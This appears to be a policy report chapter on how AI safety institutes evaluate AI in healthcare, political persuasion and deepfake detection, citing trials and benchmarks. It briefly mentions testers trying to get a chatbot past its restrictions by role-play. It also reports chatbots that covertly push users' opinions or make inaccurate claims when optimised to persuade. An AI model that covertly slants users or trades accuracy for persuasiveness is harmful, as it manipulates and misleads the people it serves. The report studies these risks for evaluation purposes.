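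During implementation, the company builds several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Verification combines measured error rates, red-teaming and reviews by medical professionals, and ends with a decision on whether to release the product. Testing continues during operation, the last phase, partly because the model's developer may update the model without notice. The group advises the company to rerun its tests regularly, and to treat dangerous advice to a patient as a critical incident that may require suspending the service.

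Each phase ends with a checklist. The checklists contain about 150 questions in total, from 20 for design to nearly 40 for implementation, and each question is linked to one or more of the ten perspectives. One design question is whether the company has ensured that nothing can be released without a safety review. A small firm can therefore see what it has overlooked without hiring an AI specialist, although the group still advises it to get outside medical and legal help.

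None of the checklists is compulsory as a whole, and the group advises companies with few resources to start with toxic output, misinformation, privacy and security. This short list leaves out high-risk and unintended use, the heading under which the group discusses chatbots that underestimate chest pain. A company that follows the advice might still catch that problem, because false reassurance also appears under misinformation. It could more easily fail to check whether people are using its product as an unlicensed doctor.

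### Testing a chatbot for chest pain

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and advises them whether to see a doctor. The steps in this example follow the guide.

The company first has to check whether the chatbot counts as a medical device. If it does, the company needs approval or certification and the guide no longer applies. The company therefore limits the chatbot to general information and advice on seeking care.

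One risk is that a user having a heart attack mentions chest pain and the chatbot suggests resting. Because the mistake could kill someone, the company must rate the risk high or critical even if it seems unlikely. The company must resolve any critical risk before release.

The company then adds safeguards. One filter checks the user's message for urgent symptoms and, if it finds any, switches the chatbot to emergency guidance. Another checks each answer for false reassurance before the user sees it. The chatbot's standing instructions forbid it to handle emergencies itself, and the screen shows an emergency number.

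Testers now type "I have chest pain" and check that the chatbot sends them to the emergency services. They repeat the test with spelling mistakes, dialect and vaguer descriptions, and try to get around the chatbot's restrictions by telling it to answer as a doctor. Doctors also write a set of test messages, some describing emergencies and some minor complaints. The company needs both, because a chatbot that sends everybody to hospital would catch every emergency but be useless.

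Under the guide, the company chooses its own thresholds in advance and has to meet them, as there is no set numerical pass mark. It should also have resolved every critical risk found in red-teaming, and its medical reviewers should have raised no serious concern about patient safety. Logging, monitoring and terms of use have to be in place. If only minor problems remain, the company can release the product to a limited group first.

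How much a pass shows depends heavily on the number of test messages. If the company requires that the chatbot miss no emergencies, a clean result on 300 emergency messages would again put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1%. But the guide allows a company to start with a few dozen examples, and with 40 messages the upper limit is about 7%. If 1,000 people with real emergencies then consulted each chatbot, the results would be compatible with up to 10 missed emergencies for the first and about 70 for the second, yet both companies could record the same pass. The healthcare group's 2025 plans included work on shared test data, which would remove much of this difference.

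### Beside the medical device regulator

Japanese law requires approval or certification for software that counts as a medical device, such as AI that supports diagnosis or treatment decisions. The group left such products out on the grounds that the law already ensures their safety. It also left out AI that works with images or speech.

The guide still covers products that can cause harm, including mental health apps, chatbots that give health advice and tools that draft medical records. One of its cases is a Belgian man who killed himself after an AI chatbot had encouraged suicide over several weeks of conversation. A product that makes no medical claims can seriously harm a person in distress, and a device regulator might never look at it. The guide fills a gap for these products, because the main alternative was the trade association's own voluntary guide.

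The weak point is the boundary between medical devices and other software. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose the company offers it for, but the harm depends on how people use it. The group warns that a product outside the device rules may in effect become a medical device when people use it for diagnosis. It recommends refusals, disclaimers, referrals to doctors and monitoring for such use. These measures are sensible, but a disclaimer also helps a company argue that its product is not a medical device, and someone with chest pain may not read it. The institute has no power to check whether a company's product has become subject to the device rules.

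The guide also leaves a gap around general-purpose chatbots. It is written mainly for companies that build healthcare products on top of existing models, but a person can also ask ChatGPT directly about chest pain. Developers of general-purpose chatbots can consult the guide, though they are not its main audience.

The guide rightly leaves the most closely regulated uses to the regulator, and it gives useful advice on many products that would otherwise get no health-specific scrutiny. It does much less about products that move between these two categories. To address those, the institute would probably need to exchange evidence regularly with the authorities that enforce the device law.

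### Ubie and the question of capture

Ubie, a Japanese company that sells AI tools to hospitals and runs a consumer symptom checker, leads the healthcare group. The other members include SherLOCK, the food company Ajinomoto, the healthcare companies MICIN and CMIC Holdings, and Awarefy, which makes a mental health app. The guide lists no hospital, patient organisation or regulator as a member. The institute's October 2025 chart of the groups does show observers, so others may have had some say.

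Ubie also leads the relevant working group in the Japan Digital Health Alliance, which has about 100 member companies, according to Innervision (2026), an article by a Ubie employee. The alliance published a guide to generative AI for health businesses in January 2024, and the institute's group used a later version as its starting point. Ubie has therefore led the work on both the industry's guide and the public institute's. One of the two Ubie speakers in Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Healthcare Sector* is a former official who spent eight years at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which helped write the government's AI guidelines.

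Ubie also sells the kind of products the rules cover. On 16 April 2026, thirteen days after the guide came out, it launched a health chatbot called Consult and said its platform had more than 13 million monthly users (Ubie, 2026). The announcement came from New York, so the timing may mean little for the Japanese market.

There is a good case for letting such companies lead, because they see problems that officials would not. Awarefy, for example, reports in the guide that some users answer its referrals with "Please don't tell me to talk to a specialist", because they cannot get help elsewhere. A tester who checked only whether the app made the referral would count these cases as successes.

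The main reason to suspect capture is that the guide's omissions suit companies that sell health AI. Companies set their own pass marks, and outside testing is recommended but optional. After a serious incident, a company should "consider" telling the affected users, and the procedure does not include a report to any public authority.

But each of these features also has an innocent explanation. The institute cannot compel anyone, and a single pass mark would make little sense for products that range from literature search to mental health support. Some of the advice goes against the members' commercial interests. The group wants companies to publish safety figures every quarter and to avoid making users emotionally dependent on a chatbot, although such dependence presumably helps user numbers. SherLOCK would gain from compulsory outside testing, but the group did not require it.

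The evidence therefore shows that the people who wrote the guide had few reasons to ask for stricter rules, but not that Ubie bent it in its own favour. Araujo and colleagues worried that officials might grow too close to the firms they test, and here the firms write the tests. The group wants later versions not to favour any one company's views. Adding seats for hospitals and patient groups would be an obvious way to achieve this, and would cost the institute little.

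### Robots, with a public body in charge

The robotics group has even closer ties to big industry, but its leader comes from a public research body. According to Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field*, Yoshihiro Nakabo of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology leads the group. Nakabo also chairs working groups on international standards for robots. The members include Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi, Panasonic and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as the Japan Quality Assurance Organization. They meet jointly with a group from a robotics industry association.

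Engineers already have safety standards for collisions and similar hazards. The robotics group wants to add the psychological and social risks of robots that talk and make decisions. One of its two test cases is a café robot, which the group planned to try out at a site that Kawasaki runs. The concerns include whether the robot will recommend alcohol to a child, or bring 100 cups because a customer asked for them. In the second test case, one or more people use AI to help them remotely supervise ten small vehicles, and the group studies how to divide the responsibility.

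An undated set of Cabinet Office slides describes another scenario, in which a care robot pushing a wheelchair has to find a route that avoids the escalator. The aim is to show that the chance of failure is below a tolerable level. The slides do not give the level, but the approach is closer to an engineering standard than the healthcare guide is, since the guide lets each company decide what counts as a pass. It may be easier to apply to robots than to medical advice, because experts can agree fairly quickly that a wheelchair should not go on an escalator, whereas doctors may well disagree about when mild chest pain needs an ambulance.

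### Uptake and the next version

According to *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイドの公開*, Japan AISI's notice announcing the healthcare guide, companies can load parts of the guide into AI tools. The institute has also published sample prompts and instructions for AI agents so that companies can automate some of the evaluation.

Version 1.0 of the guide, from April 2026, appears to be the latest, and there seem to be no public figures on how many companies use it. The group says it does not yet know whether developers will find the guide practical. In 2026 and 2027 it plans to interview companies, run pilots at several medical institutions, and consider extending the work to regulated medical software and to AI that handles more than text.

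If companies complete the checklists without much trouble in the pilots, the group will know that the guide is usable, but not whether it makes products safer. To find that out, doctors could try the same set of emergencies on products from companies that had used the guide and from companies that had not.

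## Medical chatbots: what trials with patients and doctors find that exam-style tests miss

In a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of American adults said they had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which proposes a test for this kind of advice, reports that 41% of them said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor. The models behind these chatbots do extremely well in medical exams, but when members of the public used such models in a trial to decide what to do about an illness, they got far less out of them than the exam scores would suggest. This trial is the strongest evidence for domain evaluation.

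### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran the trial from the University of Oxford and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, chosen from a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each scenario.

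Between August and October 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. In each scenario, participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

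The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
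| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

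### Where the conversations went wrong

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested alone, but mentioned one in only 66% of its conversations with participants. The participants' final answers named one even less often, by at least another 31 percentage points.

The first loss happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

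Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is a classic sign of bleeding on the brain, so a doctor would have asked about it.

The second loss happened because people could not tell the good suggestions from the bad. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants did little better in their final answers, where 39% of the conditions were right.

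*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first complaint and a tidy written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking the patient's history. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, which the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history alone agreed with the final one in 66 cases. Exam questions supply the history, so a model that answers them correctly has skipped much of the work of diagnosis.

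The fall from 95% to 34% probably overstates the damage, though. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The drop was smaller for the course of action, which had a single right answer, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The participants were also pretending to be ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly.

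### Exam questions and simulated patients

User trials are slower than automated tests, so it matters whether an automated test would have found the same problem. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests.

The researchers first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions. The models usually beat the 60% pass mark, but their scores were poor predictors of how well people would do when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

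The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, more often than real people did. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. The simulated results for naming conditions had no relationship to the human ones.

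Some evaluations still use simulated patients. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a November evaluation of tools that judge how urgently a patient needs care, uses GPT-5.2 as the triage tool, the patient and one of the judges, although people also rate some of the output. GPT-5.2 may play a more convincing patient than GPT-4o did with a one-paragraph instruction, but evaluators need to check it against real people first. Test messages written by doctors, which Japan's healthcare guide relies on, need the same check because a doctor is unlikely to leave out the detail that matters.

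### HealthBench: marking by physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, is a more realistic test than a licensing exam. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, describes it as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply to each conversation. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for harmful content. Another model checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

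Suppose a user writes that their father's speech has suddenly become slurred. The physicians might give ten points for telling the user to call an ambulance at once and four for asking when the slurring started, and deduct eight for suggesting that they wait until morning. A reply that told the user to call an ambulance but did neither of the other things would earn 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%. An exam question would give credit for answering "stroke" but not for telling the user to call an ambulance.

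*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but worst-case scores were about a third lower than the average. Models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information, the skill needed in the headache case. HealthBench therefore revealed part of the Oxford problem without recruiting patients, because doctors had decided what it should test.

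The test could not find the rest, because it ends with the model's reply and nobody has to understand or act on that reply. The company that built the test also sells the models, though it published the test for others to use.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence from working clinics comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care centres in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients. Penda built AI Consult on GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

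In early 2025 Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

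Some of what Penda learned could only have come from running the tool in its clinics. Replies slowed badly when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rebuild part of the software. During the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 13% afterwards. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the model alone would have missed the difference.

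OpenAI paid for that study and took part in the analysis, and the physicians judged only the written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, which could make their care look better than it was. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a stricter trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. OpenAI gave Penda technical help and computing credits but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

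The trial randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned them after three days and again after 14. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care and a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, but the groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that patients did better. However, a panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the notes of clinicians with the tool as better, and those clinicians had 1.74 times the odds of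 recording an appropriate diagnosis.

The tool may have improved the paperwork more than the care, or the trial may have been too small to show an improvement in care. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from an on-screen alert. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 32,000 patients. Simulations run after the trial suggested that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000.

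Clinicians also ignored much sound advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. Whether a better model would help at Penda depends on how many of its alerts clinicians would act on.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All the models in the Oxford and Penda studies are now old. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reported a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat two specialised products for doctors. The best scores were 97.4% on licensing questions and 88.0% on open-ended health conversations. But CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* points out that the comparison did not measure what happened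 to patients.

OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by saying that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one tested, which it has retired. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that the company cited internal data on errors, including in urgent situations. One of the trial's co-authors wrote in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies with newer models suggest the same problems remain.

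OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. A month later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the product's first independent safety evaluation. They gave the chatbot 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it rated 52% of the true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent, but handled the cases in between well. Doctors found these errors by writing cases at the two extremes, without a user trial, so problems communicating with the public, such as patients leaving out details, cannot explain them.

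In a more encouraging Google study, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper limit). The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

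The models' own results have clearly improved, and developers can train a model to ask about a headache's onset or to give one firm recommendation instead of several possibilities. The gap has very probably narrowed at least a little. But none of these 2026 studies repeats the Oxford comparison, which gave the same problem to people with and without a chatbot, so the gap's current size is unknown. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages and over time, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Study* (2026).

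### What a public institute could add

No AI safety institute ran any of these studies. They came from the University of Oxford, the Mount Sinai hospital system, Google, OpenAI, and Penda, which worked with Kenyan and British researchers. Public research money supported some of the work, so governments can pay for such trials without having an institute run them. An institute's independence from developers would not be new either, because the Oxford and Mount Sinai researchers were already independent.

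Some participants in the Oxford study left out a key fact or picked the wrong suggestion from a list, and people could do the same when asking about a tenancy dispute or a tax return. The findings therefore strengthen the case for testing with real users more than the case for a healthcare institute. The researchers still needed doctors, because only doctors could judge which conditions were relevant and when someone needed an ambulance, but a general institute could hire them for each study.

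Britain's institute has already run a large user trial. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants from a representative British sample of 2,302 talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships. Of these participants, 75% later reported following its advice, which did not improve their well-being. The institute used software to check the conversations for unsafe advice and found little. Unlike the Oxford team, it did not give participants a medical problem with a known answer. Hannah Rose Kirk worked on both trials.

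An institute with £66 million a year could afford to run several such trials itself for each major model. The Oxford team paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though staff and doctors cost more than that.

An institute's main advantage would be timing. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published 16 months later, by which time OpenAI had replaced the model. An institute that already gets models before release could run the same trial in the weeks before launch and publish without waiting for a journal. It could also keep its scenarios private, as Britain's institute already does with some of its methods. The Oxford team put its scenarios online, where other researchers can check them but developers can also find them. Using private scenarios and the same protocol each time, an institute could show whether the gap was shrinking from one model to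 the next, provided developers kept granting access.

Measuring effects on patients' health would need a different partner, because a trial with 100,000 patients requires a health service's clinics and records. The institute's skill with frontier models would contribute little to such a trial. Regulators may not oversee these tools either. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the main checks on the trial came from ethics committees and a safety board set up for it. An institute could test such a tool but could not order a clinic network to stop using it.

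## Democracy and information integrity: who tests AI persuasion and deepfakes

Britain's AI Security Institute helped to run two of the largest experiments on whether AI can change people's political opinions, whereas no AI safety institute ran the medical trials. Such experiments measure how far a conversation moves someone's view and how many of the AI's claims are accurate. Other researchers work on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. They study how reliably people or software can recognise a fake or trace it to its source.

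### Nineteen models and 707 political statements

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, is the larger of the two. Five of its ten authors belonged to the institute. The researchers ran three online experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for two to ten turns with one of 19 AI models, and then rated it again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular position using one of eight styles of persuasion. They compared the average final rating with that of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

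Hackenburg and colleagues count 76,977 participants, but Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, puts the number at more than 42,000 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). The figures may differ because some people took part more than once.

On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

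A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times the computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, and that were thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, from about six points to about nine, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size run on a laptop. An institute that tests only the newest and largest models would therefore miss part of the risk, because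 people can build a persuasive chatbot from a model that is already public.

The most persuasive instruction, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common worry about AI in politics, added less than half a point.

The researchers checked the facts by having a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower under the conditions that made models more persuasive. Of the claims made by the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when that model was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions.

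The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Roughly 30% of those claims (six or seven) would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments contained fewer than six checkable claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they pack more claims into a conversation. If so, a campaign could mislead voters unintentionally by asking its chatbot to be well informed. The study therefore makes accuracy seem at least as urgent a concern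 as persuasiveness.

### Debate champions, canvassers and a £1 bonus

In June 2026 the institute's researchers and their academic partners published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues). The paper compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. Three of the experiments concerned political opinions. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

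| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week ahead; typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours' practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours' paid research | 8.3 |
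| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions, with the AI that had beaten them to practise on | 9.7 |
| Six AI models | An instruction to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics and could earn up to £1,000 in prizes on top of their pay. Even so, no individual human had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did about as well as the coached debaters (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to 1.6 points) and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

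In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21p more than the control group, and people who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7p more.

The effects faded, however. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 people rated the statements again. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The donation effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

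These results make the field more urgent in one respect, because a campaign no longer needs skilled writers to hold persuasive text conversations with voters. But an effect that shrinks by about 85% in less than a year would matter most in the last weeks before a vote, or if people talked to such chatbots repeatedly.

An institute should also be careful about ranking models by how far they move opinions, because this could identify the wrong model as the most dangerous. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes, but the two kinds of effect can be uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

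### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In the experiments so far, participants had agreed to a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the persuasion is hidden in a chatbot that people use for other things. They randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

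Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

The covert effect may well have been zero, but it could also have been as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the open effect. That upper figure assumes the groups were about equal in size, which would give a simple comparison of two of them a margin of error of roughly 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that margin. The experiment also covered only one economic policy. People may discuss candidates with a chatbot more often in the month before an election.

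This is the strongest evidence that the domain is less urgent than the laboratory results suggest. It applies mainly to campaigns, which would have to get people to use their chatbots. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has the users, and if it could persuade 1% of 10 million of them, that would be 100,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues worry about this kind of influence, since suppliers of persuasive AI could decide which positions their models argue for. An institute that took the risk seriously would test the chatbots people use for hidden slant, and repeat the test after each update.

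### Persuasion outside experiments

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods, after accounting for the difficulty of reaching voters. A million dollars would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. That saving would help a campaign but would not transform an election.

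The AI Security Institute wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of people using AI for malicious persuasion at scale. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. But a covert operation that worked well might leave little evidence, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with the public.

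Experiments held around real elections are more worrying. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes studies in which chatbots argued for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. Roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author, stressed that the studies measured stated intentions, not actual votes.

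The evidence supports regular testing, especially before elections. It does not yet show enough harm to justify moving specialists away from areas such as cyberattacks.

### What a general institute needed from others

Britain's institute did much of this work without specialising in democracy. It has also published research on how people use chatbots to find political information. Its partners at Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and MIT supplied knowledge of public opinion, as hired doctors could for a medical trial. The government announced in February 2025 that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, but both persuasion papers came out after that.

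The institute's early access to models matters less for persuasion tests than for cyber tests, because academics can buy access to most models and recruit volunteers online. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Taken together, the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. An institute adds more when a model refuses to take part, because only the developer can provide a version without the refusals. In preparing *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers found that one version of GPT-5.6 refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten test runs.

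None of this required a separate institute for democracy. Work on deepfakes and foreign influence is different because it needs investigators, courts and security agencies, and other governments have organised it around those bodies.

### France's institute and the agency next door

France opened its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. Its four members are the state testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, and PEReN, which gives regulators technical help with digital platforms (LNE, 2025). LNE contributes the most testing experience, with more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robots.

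The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers INESIA together with a directorate of the economy ministry. It also houses Viginum, the agency that watches for foreign digital interference. Viginum is not a member of INESIA, so the General Secretariat is the main formal link between them. In principle, INESIA's members could still use suspicious videos that Viginum's investigators find in circulation to check whether detection tools work on real forgeries as well as on laboratory examples.

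A French Senate committee found that the secretariat's 2025 budget allocation was too small and needed topping up during the year. The committee had opposed that budget to obtain more money, mainly for Viginum. Funding rose for 2026.

The drawback of this arrangement is that it puts Viginum close to the head of government, who usually leads one side in elections. A 2021 decree limits Viginum to operations that involve foreign actors and that spread plainly false or misleading claims deliberately, artificially and on a large scale. This keeps ordinary French political argument out of its remit, but somebody still has to decide whether a claim is plainly false.

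### Fake evidence in Canadian courts

The Canadian institute took on a narrower problem. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs its research programme. One of the programme's first two projects will help courts deal with AI-made evidence (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). The project receives $700,000 over two years, about 1.4% of the institute's five-year budget.

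The team plans to work with lawyers and judges to build a tool for checking whether evidence is AI-made. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* describes the aim as supporting human judgement without replacing it. One of the researchers, Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo, told paNOW, a Canadian news site, that a tool used to help convict someone "can't just be a black and white decision". She wants it to give its degree of confidence and its reasons.

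Invented figures show why evaluating a deepfake detector takes both laboratory testing and knowledge of how courts use evidence. Suppose a tool recognises 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If courts ran 10,000 exhibits through it and 100 were fake, it would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine exhibits, so only 16% of the flagged exhibits would be fake. If lawyers instead used it only on exhibits that the other side had challenged, and half of those were fake, 95% of the flagged exhibits would be fake. The tool's laboratory accuracy would be the same in both cases, so only a domain evaluation could establish its value to a judge.

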